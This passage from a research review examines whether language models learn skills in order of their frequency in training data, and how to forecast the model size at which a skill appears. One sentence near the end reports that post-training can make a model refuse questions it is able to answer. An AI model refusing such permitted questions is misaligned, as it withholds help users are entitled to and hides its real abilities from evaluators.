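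The theory can also allow for rarer skills being harder to learn. If the number of examples needed to learn the skill of rank *k* grows as *k*^δ, the total data required grows as *k*^(α+1+δ). With α = 0.24 and δ = 0.5, a skill ranked ten times lower would need about 55 times as much data, compared with 17 times if δ were zero. Minniti and colleagues tested only the case where δ is zero. Their exponents for network size were within 6% of the predictions. Their exponents for data were off by 10–27% and depended on which part of the curve they fitted.

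They then looked for quanta in a transformer they had trained to write numbers in words, such as "three hundred forty-six" for 346. From the gradients at successive checkpoints, they extracted 13 candidate units and used them to build a simpler model, which made the same prediction as the transformer 85% of the time. In a finer breakdown into 22 units, those the transformer learned later tended to be less frequent and to involve more of the network. The method didn't impose this order, so the result gives the formula some support. But number names follow a few known rules, and Minniti and colleagues haven't yet tried the method on natural language. They point out that complex skills may develop gradually from many partly learned routines.

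### Positions in board games

In most data, common skills may also be the easy ones. Connect Four is a useful test because its most common positions are harder. They come early in the game, when many continuations remain, and an exact solver needs much more time for them than for the rarer positions near the end. Neumann and Gros studied networks trained by AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself, and found that the networks evaluated the common positions more accurately. This is good evidence that frequency can outweigh difficulty.

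The positions follow Zipf's law because games branch. Every game of Connect Four starts with the empty board, but only some games reach any one position after the first move, and that share keeps shrinking as play continues. Neumann and Gros found approximately the same pattern when the players moved at random.

Other results fit the quantization model less well. The networks' errors rose smoothly from common positions to rare ones, without the step that the model predicts between learned and unlearned quanta. Neumann and Gros think this is because positions aren't independent quanta. They also changed how randomly the trained program chose its moves, which altered the exponent for position frequencies. The exponent relating playing strength to network size changed too, but the two exponents weren't linearly related, as the quantization model predicts they should be.

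In Checkers and Oware, networks beyond a certain size played worse. Both games remove pieces as play goes on, so many different games end in the same few positions, which are therefore common in the training data. The largest Oware networks evaluated endings better than smaller networks did, but openings worse. They had improved at openings earlier in training, then got worse.

This contradicts the assumption that a larger network learns everything a smaller one does and more. Neumann and Gros suggest that self-play is the cause, because the correct evaluation of an opening changes as the players improve, whereas the value of an ending hardly changes. Ordinary pretraining text doesn't change as the model improves, so language models may not have the same problem.

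### Finding quanta before a model learns them

Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast future abilities if they could estimate how often a skill would help to predict the training text. Their method can't supply this estimate for skills that no model has learned. It works only on tokens that a model already predicts well, because if the model has no mechanism for a prediction, there is nothing to cluster.

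Researchers could find the quanta of a large model and use their frequencies to predict when smaller models learn them. This would be a fair test of the theory, but it couldn't be used to predict what a model larger than any existing one will learn. The method of Minniti and colleagues has a similar limitation, since it needs checkpoints from a completed training run. Finding quanta is also slow, as comparing the gradients of 10,000 tokens took a few hours even for the smallest Pythia model.

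*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that a cluster may not correspond to anything people would call a skill. To forecast when a model will learn long division, someone would have to know which clusters it depends on, and some of these might also contribute to unrelated tasks. If the forecast were wrong, a defender of the theory could say that long division involved an extra quantum that nobody had counted. Without an independent way to identify quanta, the theory can accommodate almost any order of learning.

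Recent applications of the theory avoid the problem of identifying individual quanta because they predict average loss, for which only the number of quanta matters. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the theory to explain why a larger model helps less when there is little unique text, since both parameters and data limit how many quanta a model can learn. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to argue that network designs able to express more kinds of computation should improve faster with scale.

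Forecasting when a model will learn a particular skill requires deciding in advance which text exercises that skill. For long division, one could count only worked examples, or also any passage where dividing two numbers would help predict the next token. If these counts differed by a factor of ten, the predicted model sizes would differ by a factor of 6.4, given an exponent of 1.24.

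## Tests of whether skills appear in order of frequency

The quantization model predicts that language models first learn the skills they use most often. To test this, researchers need to know the order in which a model learns skills and how frequent each skill is in the training data. They have made much more progress on measuring the order, because testing a series of checkpoints is easier than deciding which text exercises a skill.

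### Words and grammatical rules

Single words are easy to count, and their frequency is a good guide to when models learn them. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) compared four language models with young children and found that the children and all four models learned more frequent words earlier. Children also tend to learn words for concrete things earlier, but concreteness had no significant effect on the models.

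Learning a word is more like learning a fact than learning a skill. A grammatical rule is a better test because it applies even to words the model has rarely seen. In English, a verb must agree with its subject, so "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are", not "is". *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) examined this rule in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. The researchers trained several copies of BERT to separate the effect of a verb's overall frequency from that of how often one of its forms occurs relative to the other.

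They concluded that BERT generally applies the agreement rule correctly, but has trouble when the training text strongly favours one form of a verb and when it must work out whether a word is singular or plural. The rule applies in nearly every English sentence, but how reliably the model applies it to a particular verb depends on how frequent that verb is, much as the frequency of a number seems to affect multiplication. Whether models learn common rules before rare ones is a separate question.

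The effect of a rule's frequency can also depend on the model's task. Minniti and colleagues cite 2025 work by Cagnetta and others that used artificial data generated by layered rules. In that work, the rules' frequencies affected the learning curves differently for classification and next-token prediction.

### A similar order in different models

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* provides the most detailed evidence about the order in which language models learn skills. The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks, which mostly chain simple ones together. Some examples are:

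| Task | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a string | gTpigTHK | gTpigTHK |
| Make a noun plural | child | children |
| Translate English into French | hello | bonjour |
| Two-step arithmetic | 3 + 4, then multiply by 2 | 14 |
| Make a noun plural, then capitalise it | child | CHILDREN |
| Translate Spanish into English, then reverse | hola | olleh |

The researchers tested models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 checkpoints per model covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. They counted a task as having emerged at the first checkpoint where the model gave exactly the right answer more than 80% of the time.

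Every model learned early to copy and to answer simple questions about pronouns. Changing letter case came next, then changing the forms of words, then tasks that require knowledge, such as translation. The models learned harder reasoning and many of the composite tasks last or not at all.

To compare two models, the researchers ranked the tasks by when they emerged in each model and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Across 45 pairs of models, the correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The lowest correlation was between the smallest Pythia model and the largest OLMo-2 model. Two models with 7 billion parameters, Amber and Crystal, had a correlation of 0.87 even though Amber trained mainly on prose and Crystal's data included much more code.

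However, the average correlation of 0.81 may overstate how similar the order is across models. If a model never passed the threshold on a task, the researchers recorded the task as emerging just after the end of training. Tasks that neither model in a pair learned therefore tied for last place in both rankings, which raises the correlation.

This effect can be large. Suppose two models learn the same 45 of 90 tasks in unrelated orders, and neither learns the other 45. The correlation between their rankings would still be about 0.86, because both rankings put the 45 learned tasks ahead of the 45 unlearned ones. The real models didn't split the tasks this neatly, but accuracy on most composite tasks that involve reversing a word stayed at zero throughout training.

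The researchers also tried measuring emergence relative to each model's best score on a task. The correlations were then much lower, as this comparison of 36 pairs shows:

| When a task counts as having emerged | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy passes 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Accuracy passes 80% and stays there for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Accuracy reaches half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
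| Accuracy reaches 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

They suggest that a weak model can reach a relative threshold without being good at the task. If its best score is 4%, it needs only 2% to reach half of that, and it could do so by luck. The relative thresholds therefore probably understate the agreement, while the fixed thresholds overstate it. Tasks that the models barely learn cause both problems, so calculating the correlation only for tasks that both models learn would avoid them.

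### Composite tasks and their parts

The researchers expected composite tasks to emerge no earlier than the simple tasks that make them up. This was true in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite task emerged before one of its parts, and in 3 it emerged before both. (The study lists only 38 composite tasks and doesn't explain why the total here is 76.)

If a composite task and its two parts emerged in random order without ties, the composite would come last in a third of cases and first in another third. The results are far from this, although "no earlier" includes ties, which must be common with 91 tasks and only about 20 checkpoints per model.

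All three cases in which the composite came before both parts involve finding a first letter. The composites may have come first because their version of this step is easier. They start from a single word, while the simple task asks for the first letter of a whole sentence.

Composite tasks could emerge later even if learning the parts doesn't help the model learn the combination. Suppose a model pluralises words correctly 85% of the time and capitalises them correctly 85% of the time. If the errors are independent, it does both correctly about 72% of the time, so it would pass the 80% threshold on each part but fail on the composite.

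Frequency also predicts that models learn the parts before the combination. Any text that uses the combination also uses both parts, so each part must be at least as common. The 54 cases therefore can't show whether models need the parts first or simply learn common things first.

Changing the training data is a better way to find prerequisites. When Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark removed the simple parity tasks from training, their networks never learned the composite task. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* explains that *Skill-It*, by Chen and colleagues (2023), similarly defines one skill as a prerequisite for another if training on the first reduces the amount of data needed to learn the second.

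### Predicting a learning curve from related tasks

The researchers also tried to predict how a model's accuracy on a composite task changed during training, without using its scores on that task. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activations on prompts that it answered correctly to get a "function vector". To predict the learning curve for one task, they combined the curves for the others, relying most on tasks with similar vectors.

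The squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. The average error in accuracy was between 7 and 20 percentage points. For one OLMo-2 model, the prediction was off by only 1.7 points for translating French into English in capitals. It was less accurate for translating English into French in capitals, with an error of 6.8 points and a squared correlation of 0.51.

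Many of these predictions used curves from very similar tasks. To predict the curve for translation into capitals, for instance, the method could use the curve for the same translation into lower case. When the researchers let the method use only simple tasks, the average error rose by 13.5 points. The squared correlation hardly changed for several models, because it measures whether a predicted curve has the right shape, not whether it reaches the right level.

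The method also needs a model that already answers some of the questions correctly, because otherwise there is no function vector. So, like the search for quanta, it can't predict when a model will learn a skill that no existing model has.

### Why a stable order may not be a frequency order

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* reported results consistent with models learning frequent skills first, but it didn't measure how often each task comes up in the training text. Several other factors would produce a similar order.

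One alternative explanation is that models learn simple patterns first. The study cites Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), which found that models learn short word sequences before longer ones. But shorter sequences are also more common, because "the end of the day" can't occur more often than "the end", so this finding doesn't separate simplicity from frequency. The same is true of copying, which is simple but also often useful, because most documents repeat names and phrases. Reversing a word is rare, and also hard for a model that reads whole words or pieces of words instead of letters.

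The evidence from mathematical skills is also inconclusive. According to the same study, Mishra, Poesia and Goodman (2025) found that models learn these skills in an order that correlates with the school curriculum, even though the training text was in random order. But schools teach simple topics and prerequisites first, and these are probably also more common in ordinary text, since the web must contain many more sums than quadratic equations.

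Similar training data could also explain why different models learn skills in a similar order. All of these models trained on large amounts of English text, so the relative frequencies of many skills may be similar. Comparing Amber and Crystal could test this, because code probably contains many more examples of changing case and manipulating strings. If frequency determines the order, Crystal should learn these tasks earlier relative to the others than Amber does. The correlation of 0.87 combines all tasks, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

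What a network has learned before it sees any ordinary text matters too. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained models with 254 million parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, but gave some of them different training beforehand. One model first saw 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic, which consisted of symbolic proofs. The researchers then tested the models on 17 of the tasks from the implicit curriculum study:

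| Training before the web text | Final average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.3% |
| Sorting and set operations | 76.8% |
| Artificial languages of matched brackets | 80.3% |
| Formal logic | 87.4% |

The model that started with logic reached an average accuracy of 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than the model with no earlier training. Both models trained on the same web text, so differences in how often these skills appear in it can't explain the gap. The benefit may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers kept only tasks on which at least one of the models trained first on symbolic data passed 80%.

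The models' average loss was almost identical. Perplexity, which is computed from the loss, was only 1% lower for the logic model than for the model without earlier training. The bracket model had the same perplexity as the logic model but was 7.1 points less accurate on the tasks. This experiment shows that models can learn skills sooner without the skills becoming more frequent in the text, but a change in average timing doesn't establish that the order changed.

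### A direct test on 1,270 concepts

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* compared the order in which models learned concepts with a measure of frequency. The concepts were qualities of texts, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise or whether a story's world is coherent. Recognising these in new texts is a skill, though less clearly a procedure than arithmetic is.

To measure how well models handled a concept, the researchers had one model label texts according to a prompt. A second model was given 30 of the labelled texts and wrote down the rule it inferred from them. The first model then applied this rule to new texts. If the resulting labels matched the ones it gave under the original prompt, the concept had passed between the models.

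The researchers repeated this with 14 models of 1.2 billion to 73 billion parameters and fitted a curve relating success to the models' general capability. They took the curve's midpoint as the concept's onset, so onset here means a level of general capability, not a point in one training run.

The researchers measured frequency in the Dolma corpus because the training text of the tested models wasn't available. They counted how often each word and each pair of neighbouring words in a concept's name appeared in the corpus, then averaged the logarithms of the counts.

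If models acquire common concepts first, the frequency of a concept's name should correlate negatively with how late in training models acquire it. The correlation was +0.033, with a confidence interval from −0.022 to +0.088, so frequency did not help predict when models acquired a concept. The correlation was weakly negative (−0.18) among concepts about press releases and weakly positive among those about creative writing and humour.

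A second test used 37 concepts that some models could apply when given only the name. The researchers had decided in advance to count the result as support for the frequency hypothesis if the correlation was −0.35 or lower in both model families tested, with a confidence interval below zero. None of the 12 versions of the analysis met this standard, and most estimates were slightly positive.

Models acquired some concepts much earlier or later than their frequency predicted. In these extreme cases, "modularize longer proofs with explicit lemmas" and "surprise, incongruity, and misdirection mechanics" came much earlier, while "active voice" and "provide context and continuity" came much later. The researchers also compared 886 concepts of the more compact, checkable kind with 384 others and found that the two groups arrived equally early for their frequency, so the extreme cases don't reflect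 a general pattern of compact procedures being easier to learn than vague qualities with common names.

The result is a good reason not to use the frequency of a skill's name to forecast when a model will acquire the skill. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that exposure determines the order in which skills appear, because name frequency is only a coarse proxy for exposure, as the researchers acknowledge. A model can learn from millions of sentences in the active voice that never contain the term "active voice".

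The researchers also suggest that vague concepts tend to have names made of common words, which could hide a real benefit of exposure. The onsets are uncertain too, because success on 884 of the concepts was still rising at the most capable model, so the midpoint of the full curve is hard to locate.

### Changing how often a skill appears

Chan and colleagues added relevant text to the training data so that they would not have to search for it. They trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with sentences stating which of two countries is larger. At each checkpoint, they tried to predict the model's choices from three things: which country's name had appeared more often so far, which name came first in the question, and which country is actually larger. If leaving one out made the predictions much worse, they concluded that the model was relying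 on it.

The amount of planted text changed whether and when the models learned to compare areas:

| Planted sentences as a share of the text | How the model chooses |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | By name frequency at first, then by position in the question, and never by area |
| 0.1% | By name frequency, then by position, then increasingly by area from about 2,500 steps |
| 1% | By name frequency, then directly by area within the first 1,000 steps |

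This experiment is strong evidence that the frequency of relevant text affects when a model learns a skill. The results resemble the thresholds that Gu and colleagues found for facts and for calculating slopes. But the experiment covers one kind of skill at several frequencies, so it doesn't show that a model learns two different skills in order of frequency. One of them might need far more examples than the other.

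The frequency of the countries' names had a different effect. In ordinary text a few countries get most of the mentions, and early in training the models strongly tended to choose the country mentioned more often. When the researchers made the mentions roughly equal, this tendency weakened and the models learned to compare areas sooner. They did best when both the ordinary text and the planted sentences mentioned all countries about equally often. Equalising the mentions also meant choosing different documents, with less about American politics and more about places like Madagascar, so some of the improvement could have other causes.

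The same phases appeared in OLMo-2 models, which trained on natural text without planted sentences. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models never learned to compare areas. The 13-billion model began to do so after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. The relevant text was equally common for all four, so when a model learns a skill depends on its size as well as on frequency. The researchers didn't change the data for the OLMo-2 models, so the causal evidence comes only from the smaller models in the study.

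They also tested the largest model on other comparisons, such as which of two people was born later, and asked each question in two versions, one for the larger value and one for the smaller. At the earliest checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, name frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices in 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more familiar name is usually the wrong answer.

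A researcher who asked only which country is larger could record the skill too early, by mistaking a model's habit of choosing the familiar name for the beginnings of the skill. Asking which country is smaller would reveal the mistake. Even late in training, the small models were more accurate when the right answer was also the more common name.

### Chance differences between training runs

Baherwani and colleagues found that Pythia models learned to continue a repeated string at quite different times depending on their random starting points. The same was true of three other simple tasks, including working out who receives an object in a sentence about two people. A predictor based on frequency cannot account for these differences, because it makes the same prediction for every training run on the same corpus.

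The researchers traced the sudden improvements to changes in attention. To continue a repeated string, the model has to attend to the first copy and find what came next. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 components from the checkpoint just after a model learned a task and inserted them into the checkpoint just before. This reproduced most of the improvement, so the earlier model could evidently do the rest of the task but had not yet learned which part of the text to attend to.

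An artificial task shows that chance can determine the order in which models learn skills, as well as the timing. Models received 16 binary digits and had to produce another 16, each of which depended on the parity of a set of three input digits. The 16 rules were equally frequent, because every example used all of them, and about equally difficult, because each involved three digits. The models learned the rules abruptly, and the order and timing varied with their starting point.

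Difficulty affected learning even when frequency stayed the same. When the researchers doubled the number of digits to 32, the models almost never learned the task within 10,000 steps, except in the simplest cases, where each output depended on only one digit or on all of them. When they instead pushed a model's attention towards the right digits in the original 16-digit task, it learned almost immediately. A model can therefore fail to learn a rule that appears in every example if it has trouble finding the relevant part of the input.

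The order is still partly predictable despite chance. All ten runs learned the repetition task at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, although some smaller models never did. Chance probably matters most for small models and for skills that models would otherwise learn at about the same time. These models all have fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks are simple, so the variation could be larger or smaller for more complex skills in current models.

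Random variation between training runs also limits how accurately any predictor can order skills. If two runs of the same model on the same corpus learned skills in orders that correlated at only 0.9, even perfect frequency counts couldn't consistently predict the exact order in a new run. Some of the disagreement between the different models in the implicit curriculum study may be due to this variation.

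### Where frequency determines the order

Frequency seems to predict the order best when skills are about equally hard and don't depend on one another. The 64 parity tasks of Minniti and colleagues met these conditions, and more frequent tasks were generally learned first, though not always. If two such skills are also almost equally frequent, chance can determine which is learned first. For skills of different kinds, a large difference in difficulty can outweigh a difference in frequency. A skill ten times rarer than another may still be learned first if the model needs only a twentieth as many examples to learn it.

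Prerequisites can make skills appear in a different order than their own frequencies would predict. If a model can learn long division only after subtraction, adding worked divisions may do little until it can subtract. Adding subtraction examples may help more, even though the frequency of long division stays the same. The parity experiments support this mechanism, but there is much less evidence that one natural skill has to come before another.

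For ordinary language models, the evidence doesn't yet show how much of the order in which skills emerge is due to frequency. Because the training text of OLMo-2 is public, researchers could count the passages that exercise the easier-to-identify skills from the implicit curriculum study, such as making plurals or changing case, and compare the counts with the order of emergence.

A stronger test would be to train the same model several times on each of two corpora that differ in the relative frequencies of the skills. Each skill's difficulty and prerequisites would be largely the same in both, and the repeated runs would show how much the order of acquisition varies by chance. If skills consistently came earlier in the order with the corpus where they were relatively more common, frequency would be the most likely reason.

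## Forecasting the scale at which a skill will appear

Governments and developers preparing for a new capability want to know how large a model will be when it first has it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that policymakers need time to plan for dangerous abilities such as deception or writing malicious software. Developers and investors also base expensive decisions on what they expect future models to do.

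Researchers can often extrapolate a score that has already begun to rise, but they have no trend to extend if every existing model still scores at chance. They could still base a forecast on frequency, because they can count how often a skill appears in the training data before any model has learned it.

### The procedure

A forecaster who assumed that the threshold law for facts also holds for skills could proceed as follows:

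1. Name the skill and choose a test. For long division, this means deciding how many digits the numbers have, whether the model may write out its working, and what accuracy counts as success.
2. Count the passages in the intended training mix that exercise the skill, and divide by the size of the mix to get a share.
3. Train small models of several sizes on text with planted examples of the skill, and find the lowest share at which each size learns it.
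4. Draw a line through these thresholds on logarithmic scales and extend it to the share from step 2.
5. Repeat this for each prerequisite, and take the largest of the resulting sizes as the forecast.

If the exponent of the threshold law is *e*, the extrapolation in step 4 is

size needed = size of a small model × (that model's threshold share / the skill's share)^(1/*e*)

The planted examples are necessary because a small model trained on the intended mix will probably score at chance, whether the skill needs twice as many parameters or a million times as many. Raising their share until the small models succeed gives the forecaster thresholds to measure. Gu and colleagues similarly warn developers who use small models to choose training data that a small model's score on a rare kind of text may be little or no guide to a larger model's.

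Gu and colleagues carried out steps 3 and 4 for invented biographies but did not measure an exponent for any skill, so a forecaster would have to use the exponent for facts or measure one for the skill. If the small models lack a prerequisite for the skill, such as subtraction, the measured thresholds will be too high.

### How the errors combine

Suppose a model with 100 million parameters learns long division when one document in a thousand contains a worked example, but only one in a million does in the intended training mix. The examples are then a thousand times rarer than the small model needs. A model would need about 400 times as many parameters, or 40 billion, to learn the skill from that mix if the exponent is 1.152, as Gu and colleagues measured for biographies. It would need about 220 times as many, or 22 billion, if the exponent is 1.283, as their theory predicted.

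The following table shows what happens if the forecaster's count is also wrong by a factor of three:

| True frequency of the skill | Size needed, exponent 1.152 | Size needed, exponent 1.283 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 document in 3 million | 104 billion | 51 billion |
| 1 in a million, as counted | 40 billion | 22 billion |
| 3 in a million | 15 billion | 9 billion |

With the measured exponent, a threefold error in the count changes the predicted model size by a factor of 3^(1/1.152), or about 2.6. Together, the two uncertainties give a forecast range of 9 billion to 104 billion parameters. The range is wider for computation, which grows with the square of model size if developers increase the data in proportion, so a factor of 2.6 in size becomes a factor of nearly 7 in computation.

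A threefold error in the count is quite plausible, since only about a third of the documents that Kandpal and colleagues counted as relevant contained enough information to answer the question. The forecaster knows exactly how many examples the small models saw, so the error would inflate only the count for natural text. It therefore would not cancel out, and the predicted model size would be too low. Deciding which passages exercise a skill could easily introduce a larger error. The true exponent for a skill also may not lie between the two in the table.

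Estimating such a line from small models requires a thorough search over training settings, such as the learning rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws for average loss to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. They saw no law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, but got an accurate one with 256. The smallest models were the most sensitive to these settings, so a forecaster who tried too few combinations would probably overestimate the smallest models' thresholds the most. That would make the line too steep and the predicted size too small.

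Even with a thorough search, scaling laws fitted to separate samples of training runs made similar predictions near the data but different ones at much larger sizes. Average loss is also much smoother than the threshold for a single skill, which can vary by chance between training runs.

### The forecast of 10¹⁸ parameters

Kandpal and colleagues forecast accuracy on rare facts from model size alone. They plotted the BLOOM models' accuracy on questions from the Natural Questions dataset with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of parameter count. A straight line fitted the results with an R² of 0.98. Extended upwards, the line reached human accuracy at more than 10¹⁸ parameters.

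The introduction to the same paper gives one quadrillion (10¹⁵) parameters as an example of the size needed for competitive accuracy on such questions. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but its appendix says that the required size varies between model families and question sets.

The forecast is less certain than the good fit suggests because it extrapolates so far. The BLOOM models span 2.5 orders of magnitude in size, and the forecast extends the line by another 6.8. If accuracy rose just 10% faster than the line beyond the largest model, the required size would fall by a factor of about four. If it rose 1.8 times as fast, 10¹⁵ parameters would be enough.

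Models with about 10¹² parameters, a million times fewer than 10¹⁸, now answer many obscure questions without searching. The best score on SimpleQA Verified, for example, is 94%. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910, from web pages that a standard quality filter would discard. They then asked 32 models 1,094 questions about these facts.

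A model failed a question if it gave neither documented answer or if it added a wrong one. Five of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed fewer than 3% of the questions, while models with fewer than 10 billion parameters failed 41–81%. Kimi K3, which has more than a trillion parameters, gave both answers most often, 52.4% of the time.

These questions may be easier than their source suggests. Mother Teresa is well known, and the researchers kept only questions for which they found independent, authoritative sources for both answers. A model could also avoid failing by giving just one of the two answers.

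Neither test repeats the original measurement, so strictly speaking the forecast of 10¹⁸ remains untested. Its target was also unusually high, because the people whom models had to match could consult the relevant text. But the practical conclusion that models would need to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on rare facts now looks too pessimistic for moderately rare ones. It looks more plausible for the most obscure facts, since the best models still got about three-quarters of Li's hardest questions wrong.

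The log-linear relation between parameter count and accuracy has held up well, with an R² of 0.91 across the 93 open models in Li's fit. Extending his line gives 100% accuracy at roughly 60 trillion parameters. But on his hardest questions, a tenfold increase in parameters added only about 2 points. At that rate, going from 25% to 100% would take more than thirty tenfold increases.

Both extrapolations are unreliable because accuracy on questions of similar rarity tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow. A line fitted to the flat start greatly overestimates the model size needed. This may have happened with BLOOM, whose accuracy on rare questions was still low.

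The forecast also assumed that the training data would stay the same. Kandpal and colleagues expected larger corpora to help little, since by their results, five times as many relevant documents would add only about 7 points. Training corpora have since grown from hundreds of billions of tokens to many trillions. If a fact's share of the corpus stays constant, 50 relevant documents become 500 in a corpus ten times as large, and the fact no longer counts as rare by the original definition.

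It is less clear how much the extra data helped, since newer open models recall about as many facts as older ones of the same size. More data may have helped mainly because many earlier models trained on too little text for their size.

Many current models also "think" before answering, which the BLOOM models did not. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models couldn't recall directly. A line fitted to parameter counts doesn't account for this improvement.

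### Extrapolating test scores

If models have begun to learn a skill, a forecaster could ignore frequency and extrapolate from their test scores. One common approach is to predict a model's loss from its size and training data, then predict its score from the loss.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had used this approach. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, they got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a clear trend.

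Details of the method could also change the result. The researchers compared models trained on two web corpora, C4 and RedPajama, on questions about short passages. The RedPajama models did better when the models were matched by loss on ordinary web text, but the C4 models did better when they were matched by loss on computer code. On a common-sense task, scores rose and fell with scale in one study but improved smoothly in another, which used more answer choices.

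The 39% figure comes from one collection of models and tasks, so it isn't a general success rate. The models may also have been too small to learn some of the irregular tasks, in which case larger models could show a clear trend on them. Even so, a forecaster can't assume that a score will keep following its past trend, and has even less reason to be confident about a skill that shows no trend yet.

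The relation between loss and ability is more reliable when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities at the same loss, even if their designs differ, so researchers can compare designs by loss alone. The relation fails when the data changes, which is a problem for frequency forecasts because adding examples of a skill changes the data.

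### Fine-tuning smaller models

Snell and colleagues developed a method for forecasting the scale at which models will acquire skills they don't yet have. They take models that score at chance on a task and fine-tune them, or train them further, on examples of it. A fine-tuned model starts to succeed at a higher pretraining loss, and therefore at a smaller scale, than a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt. With more fine-tuning examples, the improvement begins at an even smaller scale.

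They describe performance as flat until the loss falls to a certain point, *E*, and then rising in a straight line:

performance = *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*

*B* is the score at chance and *A* is the rate of improvement. The point *E* depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

*E* = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*

The researchers fit *k*, α and *C* to models fine-tuned on different amounts of data. They then set *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which a model will acquire the skill without fine-tuning.

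They tested the method on four standard benchmarks, using checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters to predict when models with 7 and 13 billion would begin to improve. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss. To find out how early the method works, they then left out the more capable checkpoints:

| Benchmark | Computation for the first model with the skill, relative to the best model used in the forecast |
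|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

If data grows in proportion to model size, a model trained with 4.3 times the computation has only about twice as many parameters. The method therefore gives little warning. The results are also somewhat noisy. On GSM8K, one forecast failed even though another that used weaker checkpoints succeeded. Snell and colleagues contrast their results with OpenAI's, which used models with a thousandth of the computation to predict a score that had already begun to rise.

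They also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming test on which even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because no larger Llama 2 model existed. Results from newer models can't confirm or refute the forecast either, because it assumes the same training data as Llama 2's.

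The method doesn't require counting anything in the corpus. Snell and colleagues applied it to two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training data, and correctly predicted which would improve first on MMLU. The method does need examples of the skill, which may be hard to produce for a complex task and dangerous to produce for a harmful one. Snell and colleagues also suspect it may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, and they don't know why fine-tuning shifts the point at which models improve.

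The three approaches need different information:

| Method | What the forecaster needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency threshold | The skill's share of the training mix, thresholds from small models, and a list of prerequisites | Deciding what text exercises the skill |
| Extrapolating scores | Several models that already score above chance | Many scores don't follow a regular trend |
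| Fine-tuning | Checkpoints with known loss, and examples of the task | Short warning |

The frequency method could in principle give the longest warning, but it has the weakest track record. The evidence for a predictable threshold comes mostly from studies of facts, whereas Snell and colleagues checked their forecasts on tasks that require some skill. A forecaster could use a frequency threshold for a rough early estimate, then switch to the fine-tuning method as models approach the predicted size.

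### Forecasts for a changing training mix

A frequency forecast applies only to the training mix it was based on, and developers often change their mix. Small changes to the mix can matter a lot. Gu and colleagues continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mix that was 10% Wikipedia biographies. They then added compact entries with only a person's name, birth date and occupation, while keeping biographical text at 10% of the mix. Once these entries made up about a quarter of the biographical text, each fact appeared roughly three times as often, and the model learned 20 times as many facts.

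Rephrasing can therefore push many items over the threshold at once. A forecaster who counted only the original articles would have missed this. Pan and colleagues also describe several methods for rewriting web pages that quality filters discard, so that developers can train on them. A skill that looks rare on the web, or in last year's corpus, may be much more common in the next training corpus.

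Outsiders usually can't see these changes, and counts from open corpora don't reveal them. The measured exponent implies that if a developer added enough synthetic examples to make a skill ten times as common, a model 7.4 times smaller could learn it.

Training after pretraining makes corpus counts even less informative. Snell and colleagues show that fine-tuning a model on a task can give it a skill that it would otherwise acquire only at a larger scale. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, the model trains on text that it generates itself. The number of exposures then depends on which tasks the developer uses and how long the training runs, and counts of the pretraining corpus don't include these exposures. A forecast from pretraining counts could therefore greatly overestimate how large a finished product must be to have the skill.

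Later training can also make a model refuse questions it could answer, so a forecaster who tests a prediction on a released model could wrongly conclude that the model lacks an ability.

Finally, better training methods reduce the model size that many skills require. Li cites an estimate, the "Densing Law", that models' capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If long division followed this trend, a forecast that it requires 40 billion parameters could be correct today, but fewer than 4 billion would be enough a year later. The estimate describes general capability, so an individual skill could improve faster or more slowly. Li found no such trend for facts, so a threshold for facts measured on today's models should remain useful for longer.
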